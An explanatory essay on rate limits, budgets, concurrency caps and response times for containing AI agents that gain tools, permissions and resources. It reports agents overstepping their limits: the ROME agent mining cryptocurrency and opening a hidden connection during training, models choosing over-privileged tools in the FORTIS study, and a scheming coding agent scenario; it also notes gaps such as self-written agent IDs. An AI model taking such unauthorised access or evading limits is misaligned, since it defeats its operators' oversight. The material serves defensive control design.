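# Limiting how quickly an AI agent can gain tools, permissions and resources

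## What is being limited, and why speed matters

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes such systems as pursuing complex goals over time, with external tools and only limited or intermittent human oversight. People already use them to write software, run parts of a business and handle personal errands. Because an agent can act many times while a person is still reading about its first action, operators limit how fast it can act and how fast it can gain tools, permissions and resources. These limits work only if someone uses the extra time to notice a problem and stop it.

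Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent, built on Anthropic's AI model Claude, that ran a vending machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. It lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The damage was trivial because the agent had only one vending machine to run. An agent with more tools, permissions and resources can do more damage, and some agents can gain many of these in an afternoon.

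### What an agent holds

Suppose a company sets up an agent to help with customer support. On its first day the agent has one tool, which reads the ticket system. A tool is any function an agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a shell, a database or a payment service. The agent also has a permission, which is an authorisation, enforced outside the model, to use a given tool or resource in a given way. This agent may only read tickets. It proves that it has the permission by presenting a credential, which is a key, token or password that the ticket system recognises.

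Then an engineer tired of restarting a crashed server at night gives the agent credentials for the company's cloud account. The finance team adds a payment card for refunds. Someone switches on a feature that lets the agent start sub-agents, which are other agents that it directs, and soon it runs ten. Each step has a sensible reason, but an agent that could once only read complaints can now rent computers, spend money and work on eleven tasks at once. Everything it has gained counts as a resource, which is anything an agent can accumulate and use to do more, such as computing time, money, credentials, data, accounts or other agents.

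Limits need to be enforced outside the model because the model may misread or ignore an instruction, such as one telling it to leave the payment card alone. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes handling an agent's skills much as a phone handles its apps: each skill declares the permissions it needs, the user approves them, and the software running the agent checks them at every tool call. According to the paper, current agents have only a limited version of this. Permissions also differ greatly in how much they allow. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of permission to run arbitrary code on a machine, which leaves the human overseer practically out of the loop. This single permission includes most of the others in practice.

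Operators can limit three things, which are often confused: what an agent may do, such as reading tickets but not deleting servers; how much it may use in total, such as $500 a month; and how fast either can grow. With only a $500 budget, an agent can spend the whole sum in a minute, while a limit of $20 an hour with no budget allows it to spend $14,400 in thirty days. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage clusters of servers, combines several limits for this reason. On live systems, its agents may read freely and propose changes, but they need approval to make a change and cannot delete anything. They also have budgets for tool calls, model usage and money, and a limit on the number of changes they can make in a given period.

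### Why growth compounds

Total spending grows linearly when the hourly rate is fixed. The number of credentials and sub-agents can grow faster, because each one may lead to more. A cloud credential, for example, may open a store that holds other keys or let the agent create new ones. A support agent can also gain a password when a customer pastes one into a ticket.

*Nested sub-agents and authentication*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source agent program OpenClaw, lists default limits of five active children per agent and five levels of nesting. Together, these limits allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125, or 3,905, sub-agents under a single main agent, far more than a setting of "five" suggests. Memory, money or the model provider's own quotas would probably stop the growth much sooner. Each orchestrating agent also gets its own allowance of simultaneous runs, separate from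 its parent's, and every sub-agent can fall back on a shared set of credentials, so it has access to them as soon as it starts.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the equivalent page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a different arrangement, in which a session by default cannot start another sub-agent while twenty are running, and nesting stops three layers down. Neither limit caps the total number of sub-agents started over a session, so an agent could in principle start thousands one after another and rarely have more than a handful running at once.

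Delays in responding matter more when the number of agents compounds. Suppose the support agent and each of its copies could start one new copy every ten minutes. There would be 64 agents after one hour and 4,096 after two, so a team that took two hours to react instead of one would face 64 times as many.

### Why an agent would reach for more

An agent doesn't need to be malicious to seek more access. If it can't fix a customer's problem because it lacks a key, it can do its job better with the key. Theorists call the general version of this idea instrumental convergence. They argue that resources, information and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the idea to Omohundro and Bostrom and tests it formally by modelling what a rational agent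 with randomly generated goals would tend to choose in a branching tree of options. He finds that the idea holds up in part but has limited predictive value, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical, and argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish a claim strong enough to support fears of AI disempowering humanity.

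The case for limiting the support agent still holds despite that criticism because it assumes only that extra access sometimes makes a task easier and that agents sometimes take it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads its user's bank activity to help with a trip budget, which looks helpful but which nobody authorised.

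*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such choices are by giving ten models ordinary requests about email, shopping and files, each of which a narrow tool or a broader one could satisfy. When asked to pick a skill (a packaged set of instructions for a type of task), the models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, mostly by picking one with more privilege than the job needed. When then asked to pick tools within an assigned skill, they failed on 45.2% to 66.6%. The broader options usually required fewer details from the model, so convenience may explain much of this.

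The figures need some discounting. The researchers never told the models to prefer the least privilege or showed them the privilege levels. In the tool-picking test, a single surplus tool counted as overreach, and about a third of GPT-5.4's failures were empty or unreadable answers. The models also only named tools and never ran them. The test still supports the modest conclusion that operators should not expect models to show restraint by default.

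*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by the developers of an agent model called ROME, describes a stranger episode. During training, the agent diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection from a training server to an outside address. No prompt asked for these actions, and the task did not require them. This is the developers' account of their own system, and the episode does not fit the theory well, because mining did not help with the assigned task. But it does show an agent using resources without authorisation or instruction.

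### Detection, decision, containment

Response time is the time from the start of unwanted activity until it stops, and it has three parts. Detection lasts until a person or a monitor notices the activity. Decision lasts until a response is chosen by a person or set by a rule. Containment is the work of stopping the activity, such as revoking keys, freezing the agent's card and shutting down sub-agents.

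Suppose the support agent begins renting cloud servers at 2:00, and a billing alert goes off at 2:40. The engineer on call spends fifteen minutes finding out whether a colleague ordered the machines, then five minutes revoking the credential. Stopping the agent takes an hour, enough time for 3,600 actions at one per second. Revoking the credential faster would save at most five minutes.

Detection also involves identifying the cause of an alert. The ROME team learned of the mining when a firewall flagged a burst of violations. They first treated it as a conventional security incident, perhaps a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. The violations kept recurring across training runs, and the team only discovered that the agent had started the activity itself after matching the firewall's timestamps against the agent's logs.

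Decisions also stall because nobody has agreed beforehand what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the research organisation RAND, finds no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. One remedy is to decide early. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that some defensive actions, such as cutting off a computer that is leaking data, cannot wait for a person. It recommends that an accountable person define in advance which actions the machine may take at speed, and allow only those the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. On this view, slowing everything down would be a mistake because it would also slow the defence.

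Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the usual containment tools carry over well. An emergency switch with preset triggers works only if someone foresaw the triggering event, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which doesn't exist for money sent to a stranger. RAND adds that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. This is the most direct reason to limit how quickly an agent gains resources, as well as how quickly it acts.

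### The limits, and what they are for

There are several kinds of limit. A rate limit caps actions, or use of a resource, per unit of time, often with a burst allowance that lets a set number through at once before the steady rate applies. A concurrency cap limits how many actions or agents can run at the same time. A budget caps total use over a task or period, however slowly the agent uses it. A staged permission grant gives the agent permissions in steps, each depending on elapsed time, evidence or a person's approval. A physical rate limit comes from hardware or a material process, such as the number of processors in a room, and no software command available to the agent can raise it. Operators often add a circuit breaker, an automatic halt or slowdown that triggers when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, for instance, the breaker trips after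 repeated failed repairs of the same object and hands the problem to a human.

Many rate limits that an agent meets in practice are designed only to protect servers from overload. Suppose the company's ticket system accepts 100 requests a second from each key because its database can handle that load. The support agent could then copy 360,000 tickets in an hour, which may be every ticket the company has. A request to create an administrator's key puts almost no load on the cloud provider's servers, but even one such request may give the agent too much access.

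The same number rarely works as both an overload limit and a safety limit, because the first counts load and the second has to count consequences. A safety limit also has to cover everything the agent controls, since ten sub-agents with ten keys may otherwise get ten quotas. Claude Code does pool usage in one respect, by counting a sub-agent's requests toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. Operators can't solve the problem just by lowering the server's limit. Five actions an hour might let an engineer check every change to the cloud account, but an agent that can read only five tickets an hour is useless. A quota too high for any clerk to reach was not much of a safeguard, but it didn't need to be when the users were clerks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a related criticism of access systems in general, that they were built for human users and do not fully account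 for the scale and speed of agents.

Any of these limits must therefore leave enough time for detection, decision and containment together, and people must use that time. Mathematical models of how slow is slow enough address the first condition, given a growth rate and a response time. The second is harder. *AI Security Priorities* warns that people who must approve actions they did not initiate will tire and start rubber-stamping. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, likewise cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An hour's delay gives little protection if a tired engineer spends it clicking "approve" forty times. The law does not guarantee that people will use the time either. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them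 effectively, but on Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, the companies that deploy those systems need not put the oversight measures into practice.

Evidence on the two halves comes from several kinds of sources. Mathematical models give exact answers, but these are only as good as the growth rates and response times used in them. Software tests can establish that a limit blocks what it is meant to block, but they usually don't include a human responder. Computer networks and financial markets have used throttles and trading halts for much longer, though on worms and traders rather than AI agents. Studies of human reviewers are relevant to whether people use the time they get. The closest match to the situation that the limits are meant for comes from reports of a single incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

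## How slow is slow enough: models of speed and response time

Operators who know how much damage they can tolerate and how long they take to respond can calculate the highest speed to allow. The calculation is simple for one agent under a steady limit. It gets harder when agents can start other agents, and for some kinds of harm it has no answer.

### The token bucket

The usual model of a rate limit with a burst allowance is the token bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, describes an imaginary bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate and overflows when full. Each action uses up one token. When the bucket is empty, the software can delay or drop the next action, which slows the agent down, or mark the action and let it through, which does not.

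Call the bucket's capacity b (the burst allowance) and its refill rate r. In any period of length T, the agent can take at most

b + rT

actions. To see why, start with a full bucket of b tokens. At most rT more arrive during the period, and each action costs one. Wroclawski (1997), in *Controlled-Load Network*, an internet standard, applies the same rule to data and requires it to hold over all time periods. So it doesn't matter when the trouble begins, and an agent that has sat idle for a week has still saved up only b.

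Suppose the support agent begins issuing refunds it shouldn't, and its operators take 75 minutes to detect this, decide what to do and revoke its access. With a burst allowance of 20 and a refill rate of 5 a minute, the agent can issue 20 + 5 × 75 = 395 refunds in that time.

If the company can tolerate N refunds, b + rT must not exceed N, so r must not exceed (N − b)/T. If N is 100, the rate can be at most (100 − 20)/75, or about 1.07 a minute. The operators could instead keep the rate of 5 a minute and cut their response time to 16 minutes, since 20 + 5 × 16 is also 100. Removing only the burst allowance would help much less, because 75 minutes at 5 a minute still allows 375 refunds. If b is larger than N, no refill rate is slow enough, because the agent can issue more than N refunds in the first second.

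Some limits also include a peak rate, which controls how fast the agent can use its burst. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) gives the combined rule for network data. Applied to single actions, the rule sets the ceiling at the smaller of 1 + pT and b + rT, where p is the peak rate. A peak rate of 10 a minute would hold the support agent to 11 refunds in the first minute instead of 25. After about four minutes the peak rate makes no difference to the total, so it is useful only alongside a very fast response.

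If ten sub-agents each get their own bucket of this size, together they can issue 3,950 refunds in 75 minutes instead of 395, so all ten have to share one bucket.

A budget works like a bucket that never refills. Its limit doesn't depend on the response time T, so a budget of 100 refunds still caps the total at 100 if the response comes late or not at all. However, it also blocks legitimate refunds once those 100 are used.

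### From a concurrency cap to a rate

A cap on how many agents run at once doesn't say how many actions they take. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, supplies the missing step. As Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, states it, the average number of items in a system (L) equals their average arrival rate (λ) times the average time each one spends there (W):

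L = λW

Here the items are actions in progress. If ten agents are always busy and each action takes 2 minutes, then λ = 10/2, or 5 actions a minute. In an hour the agents work 600 agent-minutes, and each action takes two of them, so they complete 300 actions. Little's proof works the same way, by adding up the time all the items spend in the system and dividing the total in two different ways.

Little's law is exact for a period that has already happened, but Little is clear that it concerns measurement and doesn't forecast anything. A concurrency cap therefore doesn't fix the future rate of actions. If a faster model cuts the time per action from 2 minutes to 10 seconds, the same ten agents take 60 actions a minute, and the total over 75 minutes rises from 375 to 4,500 under the same cap. Claude Code's default limit of twenty running sub-agents allows about ten new ones a minute if each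 lasts two minutes, and far more if each lasts a few seconds. An operator who wants a cap to limit speed also has to enforce a minimum time per action or add a rate limit.

### Compounding and capped growth

So far the number of agents has been fixed. Suppose instead that every agent can start a copy of itself every 15 minutes. The number of agents then doubles every 15 minutes, so one agent becomes 32 after 75 minutes and 1,024 after 150. If a shared limit allows only one new agent every 15 minutes, no matter which agent requests it, there are 6 agents after 75 minutes and 11 after 150.

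Because growth compounds, tolerating more damage adds surprisingly little response time. Raising the number of agents a company can cope with from 32 to 320 extends the time it has to respond from 75 minutes to only about 125.

Capped growth can still do harm. If each agent issues one refund a minute, the doubling population issues 465 refunds in 75 minutes and the capped one issues 225. Over 150 minutes the capped population issues 825, because more agents are working in each successive quarter of an hour. The operator therefore still needs a limit on refunds shared by all the agents.

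Slowing each agent's copying restrains growth less than limiting how many new agents the whole group can start. Suppose each agent copies itself ten times more slowly, once every 150 minutes. After a day there would still be nearly 800 agents, against 10 if the whole group could start only one new agent every 150 minutes. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, describe the same problem with computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. They write that limiting how fast each machine contacts new ones can slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every machine has the limit, but that the growth stays exponential.

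### How fast a response must be to contain a worm

Moore and colleagues wanted to know how quickly a defence has to react to contain such a program. They based their simulations on Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001. Their model comes from the study of infectious disease and sorts vulnerable machines into infected and susceptible ones. If i is the infected share, it grows at the rate

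di/dt = βi(1 − i)

where β is the rate at which one infected machine finds vulnerable ones. Growth is exponential at first and slows as the worm runs out of machines to infect. The simulated worm sends 10 probes a second to random internet addresses. There are 2³² of these, about 4.3 billion, and 360,000 of them are vulnerable, so an infected machine finds a vulnerable one about once every 20 minutes.

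The researchers' reaction time includes detecting an infection, telling every participant about it, and switching on the block. They called a defence completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. To meet this standard, blacklisting, which blocks each infected machine by its address, had to react in less than 20 minutes. Content filtering, which blocks any message that carries the worm's signature, could take up to 2 hours.

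The 20-minute deadline matches the time an infected machine takes to find its next victim. If the defence blocks infected machines, on average, before they infect another, the outbreak dies out. If it reacts more slowly, the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine. Content filtering can react more slowly because one signature stops every copy at once. Similarly, operators who revoke sub-agents' keys one by one have to act faster than each sub-agent starts another, while operators who can switch off a permission that all the sub-agents share have more time.

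An earlier talk from CAIDA, an internet research group, gives figures that are easy to confuse with these. A slide in *Fundamental Limits on Blocking Self-Propagating Code* (2002) sets deadlines of 25 minutes for blocking sources and 3 hours for blocking content, also at 10 probes a second. Those deadlines allow the worm to reach 10% of vulnerable machines instead of 1%. At the 1% threshold, the talk gives the same 20 minutes and 2 hours as the paper.

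Faster worms leave much less time to respond. Moore and colleagues found that, for a worm that sends 100 probes a second, keeping infections to 10% requires a response within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with content filtering. At 1,000 probes a second, the limit is 2 minutes even with content filtering. They assumed that specialists would need at least 24 hours to develop and deploy a cure, and concluded that containment has to be automatic.

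These deadlines also assume that every machine takes part in the defence. The researchers then tried a more realistic arrangement in which only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, covering 99.7% of the paths between networks. Even when the defence reacted in under a second, a worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining 0.3% of paths. This is probably the most important result for anyone limiting agents, because a fast response can't make up for a route that the limit doesn't cover, such as one forgotten credential.

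The exact minutes matter less. With the paper's inputs, the simulated worm doubles about every 14 minutes at first, but a CAIDA presentation reports that the real Code Red doubled every 40 minutes. The same presentation gives a doubling time of about 8.5 seconds for Slammer, a later worm. At that rate, one infected machine would become more than a hundred within a minute. Agents don't spread by probing random addresses, so an operator would have to measure how fast their own agents can multiply.

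How far a worm spreads also depends on chance. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs. The researchers designed for these runs, reasoning that a defence built for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

### Fixed delays and faster agents

A rate limit slows an agent only when it acts faster than the limit, whereas a mandatory authorisation delay makes every agent wait, however fast it is. If a task needs four approvals that take half an hour each, the agent waits two hours in total. An agent that needs 10 minutes for the work itself then takes 130 minutes, which is 13 times as long. An agent that needs five hours takes seven, which is 1.4 times as long. Doubling the first agent's speed would save only five minutes, because nearly all of its total time is spent waiting, which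 a more capable agent can't shorten.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, found the same effect in simulations. The simulated agents search a large pool of mostly useless ideas and must test an idea to learn whether it works. Skilled agents can't run a test any faster than others. An agent's skill, s, is the probability that it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share q of the pool is useful, the chance of a useful pick is s + (1 − s)q. With q at 5%, a regular agent (s = 0.1) picks a useful idea about one time in seven, and a very capable one (s = 0.9) nine times in ten.

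Luuk then added authorisation delays to ten ideas that many others depended on. A delay increased the time a test took from 1 unit to 20 in the digital version, and from 100 units to 500 in the physical version. Each figure below is the average time to finish over 100 runs.

| Setting and agent | No delays | Ten delays | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, regular | 90.3 | 146 | 1.6× |
| Digital, very capable | 10.5 | 51.5 | 4.9× |
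| Physical, regular | 8,753 | 10,093 | 1.2× |
| Physical, very capable | 979 | 1,846 | 1.9× |

The delays slowed the very capable agent more in proportion, because it had wasted so little time before, but they added less time in absolute terms. In the digital version, they added 41 units to its time and about 56 to the regular agent's, and the very capable agent still finished in roughly a third of the regular agent's time. The result therefore supports delays as a way to narrow the proportional gap between agents, but not as a way to make a more capable agent slower than a weaker one.

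The very capable agent also put off the delayed steps, because it ranked ideas by how much each gained per unit of time. It did the quick work first, at full speed, and was then held up by authorisations. Such delays give an operator no extra time to notice what the agent does before it reaches the delayed steps.

Luuk says that the simulation illustrates his argument and isn't an empirical model of deployed systems. It favours the defence in that agents can't get around the authorisations. But it also puts the defence at a disadvantage, because each authorisation is only a delay, with no reviewer who might catch a problem and refuse the request.

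### When the response time is uncertain

The b + rT ceiling is a mathematical result that holds for an agent of any ability, as long as the software enforces the limit on every route to the action. But the value of T can't be derived mathematically, so an operator has to measure it or guess.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows how misleading a median response time can be. The study simulated responses to 73 cyberattack cases, using verdicts from a language model that sorted the alerts. When a person reviewed every alert, the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes. In that time, the support agent could issue about 164 refunds at its original settings. But the median covers only the 32 attacks that were contained, so a limit based on it would have been strict enough for about 16 of the 73.

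Automatic containment cut the median to 8.9 minutes, but it contained only 17 attacks, partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks. It also acted against harmless activity about twice a day. An operator who compared only the medians would choose the automatic system and let more attacks through.

The right limit also depends on how response time is measured. *AIR* (2026), which presents a system for handling incidents inside an agent's own loop, measures the time from a rule triggering to the system confirming an incident, and then the time needed for containment and recovery. It warns against comparing these times with conventional measures of security breaches, which often run from days to months. If the true response time were three days, holding the support agent to 100 refunds in that time would mean allowing about one every 54 minutes after the initial burst.

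Relying on the average response time is especially risky when agents multiply. Suppose the number of agents starts at one and doubles every 15 minutes. If the operators respond in 30 minutes half the time and in 120 minutes the other half, they will face 4 agents half the time and 256 the other half, for an average of 130. Calculating from their average response time of 75 minutes would give only 32. The slow responses account for almost all of the harm, so the operators should plan around them.

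The formula also doesn't account for the fact that T often depends on r. Many alarms go off when a total crosses a threshold. Suppose an alarm sounds at the 200th refund and the operators need another 20 minutes to decide and act. At 5 refunds a minute the total is 300, and at 1 a minute it is 220. Slowing the agent cuts the refunds issued after the alarm from 100 to 20, but it also delays the alarm from 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes. Whatever the rate, the total will reach 200 unless someone lowers the threshold or notices the problem another way.

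### Unequal harm and the first irreversible action

Counting actions makes sense only if they do similar amounts of harm. A single $50,000 refund may do far more harm than a hundred $5 refunds. One remedy is to require more tokens for actions that could do more harm. Networks do something similar when they require one token per byte, so a large packet uses more of the allowance than a small one. An operator could require the support agent to use 1 token to read a ticket and 10 to issue a refund. The ceiling then applies to total harm, provided the token amounts accurately reflect the harm each action could do. An action that requires more tokens than the bucket can hold can never go through.

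Adding up the harm scores of individual actions can misstate their combined harm. For example, reading one half of a password does little damage, but reading both halves may do a great deal.

A rate limit does not prevent a first action that is catastrophic by itself. Suppose the agent deletes the company's only copy of its customer records. The tolerable number of such actions is zero, so the formula gives a refill rate of −b/T, which is negative and therefore impossible. The deletion needs only one token, and a bucket that allows a burst already holds one. A budget has the same problem if it permits even one such action.

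Limiting the number of actions can still reduce the risk of an accident. If each action independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, 395 actions would carry a risk of about 33%, and 100 actions about 10%. But this assumes disasters happen at random. An agent that intends to delete the records, or wrongly believes the task requires it, can do so on its first try.

The protection therefore has to come before the action takes effect. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines this problem for an agent that writes software. A developer may promise to take the agent down once someone confirms that it is scheming (secretly working against its operators), but by then its code may already be running in a product. The paper proposes holding all of the agent's code until it passes review, so that a slow investigation can't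 let unreviewed code through. It acknowledges that some problems will surface only after the code has passed, and for those it proposes tracing everything the agent contributed since its last clean state and pulling it back for another check. That works only for things the company can still pull back, such as code in its own products.

A fixed waiting period can also help if people can cancel the action while it waits. If they need 75 minutes to respond, holding a payment for two hours gives them time to cancel it. Luuk acknowledges that controls like these can't stop an agent that gets around them and acts as soon as it gains access, for example by making machine-speed financial transfers or using a credential to change cloud systems. Holding every action would make most agents too slow to be worth using, so operators have to decide in advance which actions are irreversible and hold only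 those. If they miss one, the agent can take it without waiting.

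## Rate limits, concurrency caps and budgets in agent software

Operators usually enforce these limits in a gateway, a program that sits between an agent and the tools or models it uses. The agent sends each call to the gateway, which passes the call on only if it is within the limits. The gateway can't count calls that the agent makes by another route, such as a direct connection with a password it found in a ticket.

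### One tool call through a gateway

When the support agent asks to refund a customer $40, the gateway first has to identify the agent. The gateway in Kong's *Rate Limiting Advanced Policy* uses the caller's authenticated identity if there is one, and otherwise the caller's internet address. An address is a poor substitute because agents on the same server may share an address, and therefore a single limit, and an agent can get a separate limit for each server it rents.

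Next, the gateway looks up the agent's counters. Say the agent has issued 3 refunds in the past minute, against a limit of 5, and $430 in refunds today, against a budget of $500. The new $40 refund fits within both, so the gateway reserves the money by raising the day's total to $470 before forwarding the call. This leaves only $30 for a second request arriving a moment later. If the refund fails, the gateway returns the $40 to the budget.

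When a call would exceed a limit, the gateway can queue it or refuse it. Queuing suits a rate limit, because the call can probably go through within a minute or so. It is less useful for an exhausted budget, which may not reset until the next day or at all.

Agents often retry refused requests. Kong's *Rate limiting window types* describes a sliding-window limit that counts refused requests as well as accepted ones, so a program that keeps sending requests too fast stays blocked until it slows down. This would frustrate a developer whose program retries too often, but it is useful against an agent stuck in a loop.

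### Fixed and sliding windows

Many gateways count requests within a time window instead of using a token bucket. A fixed window starts and ends at set times, and the count resets to zero when each window ends. A sliding window always covers the most recent period, such as the last ten minutes.

Cloudflare's *Rate limiting*, which documents its gateway for AI models, gives an example with a limit of ten requests per ten minutes. Fixed windows run from 12:00 to 12:10 and from 12:10 to 12:20, so an agent can send ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11, and all twenty go through. A sliding window would refuse the second batch because the agent had already made ten requests in the previous ten minutes.

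A fixed window can therefore let through twice the limit in a short time, but the excess is proportionally smaller over a longer period. During the support team's 75-minute response time, an agent could send at most 90 requests under the fixed window, because 75 minutes can overlap nine windows, and at most 80 under the sliding window.

The difference between fixed and sliding windows is larger when the window is long. Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) suggests budgets such as $200 a day for each user. If that budget resets at midnight, an agent can spend $200 just before midnight and another $200 just after. A sliding 24-hour window would limit the total to $200.

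Any tight limit also blocks legitimate bursts. Suppose a service outage leads to 60 valid refund requests at once, and the agent can issue 5 refunds a minute. Without a burst allowance, the queue takes about 12 minutes to clear. With an allowance of 20, the agent issues 20 refunds immediately and the rest over 8 minutes. An allowance of 60 would remove the wait, but an agent issuing refunds by mistake could also issue 60 at once. Counting requests doesn't distinguish the two cases. Operators who know about an outage can raise the allowance temporarily, but this requires someone to be monitoring the system.

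### What to count

A slow loop can stay under every rate limit while its costs mount. Suppose two agents keep asking each other for clarification once a minute, at $0.50 per exchange. A limit of 5 calls a minute would never take effect, and the agents would spend $720 a day. A $50 budget for the task would stop them after 100 exchanges, or an hour and 40 minutes. If the budget renewed every day, the loop would cost $50 a day until someone noticed.

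Counting rounds of work doesn't solve this, because the cost of a round varies. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested several popular agent programs on a task that made them retry repeatedly. Some limited only the number of rounds or turns. Measured against a cap of about half a cent, these programs overspent by up to 1,395% with an Anthropic model that wrote long answers. Khan acknowledges that the limits weren't designed to control spending, but developers sometimes use them that way.

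Tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, are closer to what model providers charge for. But agentgateway's *Budget and spend limits* notes that a token cap gives only an estimate of spending, and the estimate becomes less accurate when prices change. A cap in dollars avoids that problem if the gateway knows the prices. Cloudflare's spend limits cover only models with known pricing, and its *Spend limits* page describes the tracked costs as best-effort estimates.

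A budget for model usage also doesn't limit most of the harm a tool can do, since an agent might issue a $5,000 refund using only a cent's worth of tokens. Refunds, new credentials and new sub-agents therefore need their own counters. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose setting several ceilings together. Their example allows an agent 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5, and a contract can also cap web searches and computing time. The contract also sets a maximum duration, so an agent can't run indefinitely even if it spends little. Reaching any one of these ceilings ends the agent's work.

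Some budgets redirect the agent instead of stopping it. Cloudflare's gateway blocks further requests by default, but operators can set it to switch to a cheaper model when the main model's budget runs out. Cloudflare presents this as a way to keep engineers working after they reach a hard cap. This is sensible for controlling bills, but a runaway agent would keep all its tools and continue on the cheaper model. Kong's gateway has a related gap. According to *AI Rate Limiting Advanced Policy*, Kong applies limits to the model the caller requested, so a request redirected after a failure may succeed even if the second model has reached its own limit.

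### Sharing one allowance among sub-agents

Suppose the support agent may make 5 calls a minute and spend $50 on a task, and it starts 20 sub-agents. If the gateway gives each sub-agent the same limits, together they can make 100 calls a minute and spend $1,000 on the task.

| Arrangement | Each sub-agent | All 20 together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | 5 calls a minute, $50 | 100 calls a minute, $1,000 |
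| One allowance, divided equally | 1 call every 4 minutes, $2.50 | 5 calls a minute, $50 |
| One allowance, shared | Whatever the others leave | 5 calls a minute, $50 |

The total stays at $50 whether the allowance is divided among the sub-agents or shared. If it is divided, a sub-agent that needs $3 has to stop even if the others have barely spent anything. A shared allowance lets a single sub-agent in a loop use up the money before the rest have started. Khan gave four sub-agents a shared budget of five cents. The work was uneven, at 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, but the cap held, with four cents spent in total.

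Ye and Tan combine the two approaches. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out may not add up to more than its own:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

where B is the parent's budget and each b is a sub-agent's. The parent can divide the money equally, by the expected difficulty of each task, or by request. It typically holds back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs, and sub-agents that finish early return what they haven't spent. With a tenth held back from $50, each of the 20 sub-agents would get $2.25. A sub-agent that started three more could give those three at most $2.25 between them. The total therefore stays at $50 however many levels of agents there are, which a limit on the number of children cannot achieve by itself.

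The same rule could apply to anything the operator counts, such as refunds or new credentials. But it doesn't limit how fast the money is spent, so the operator still needs a shared rate limit.

A single gateway setting may determine whether agents share an allowance or each get their own. In Cloudflare's gateway, a rule without conditions gives all requests one budget, while a rule split by agent ID gives each agent a separate one. An operator can use both to cap each agent and also cap the group below the sum of the individual limits. The agent ID is a label attached to the request, so an agent that can write the label itself could invent a new ID and get a new budget. Cloudflare can instead attach a user's ID automatically after that user signs in, which is much harder for an agent to change.

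Docker's *Budget*, from documentation for software that runs agents, describes a simpler arrangement. All the agents in a run share a single limit on money, tokens or time, and the run stops if they exceed it. Runs have no budget unless an operator sets one.

### Checking before or after the call

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to add up costs after each call and stop when the total reaches the limit. The total is accurate, but the last call can exceed the budget. If an agent has spent $49.90 of $50 and its next call costs $8, it will have spent $57.90. If 20 sub-agents sharing that budget each make such a call at the same moment, the total is $209.90.

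Ye and Tan acknowledge that their system cannot stop one expensive call from exceeding the budget, because the number of tokens a model uses is known only when the call finishes. The system can only prevent the calls after it. Cloudflare's gateway works similarly. It checks whether the budget has run out before it forwards a request but records the cost afterwards, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit.

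Checking the budget before a call means estimating the most the call could use and reserving that amount. The check and the reservation have to happen as one step. Otherwise, several sub-agents can read the same balance, each find it sufficient, and together exceed it.

Khan reproduced this with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units, where each unit was a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, but the software estimated its cost at 31.

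| How the software handled the budget | Budget | Calls made | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, check and recording separate | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared, check and reservation in one step | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Divided equally | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided equally | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The first version exceeded its budget in all 30 trials, and the others never did. The repetitions add little evidence, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, but the mechanism is clear from the arithmetic. The table also shows that the protected versions made fewer calls than the budget allowed. The 60 units were enough for two calls. The version with one-step reservations made only one, because each call was estimated at 31 units and two would have required reserving 62. The divided version made none, because each share of 20 units was too small for a call.

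Khan's own budget software is written in Rust, a programming language that can check a program before it runs and reject it if it copies a budget or spends it twice. A careful programmer can enforce the same spending limit in other languages, and Khan found that a short counter in Python worked equally well for a single agent. But with the Rust version, a programmer who forgets to combine the check and the reservation gets an error message instead of an overspent budget.

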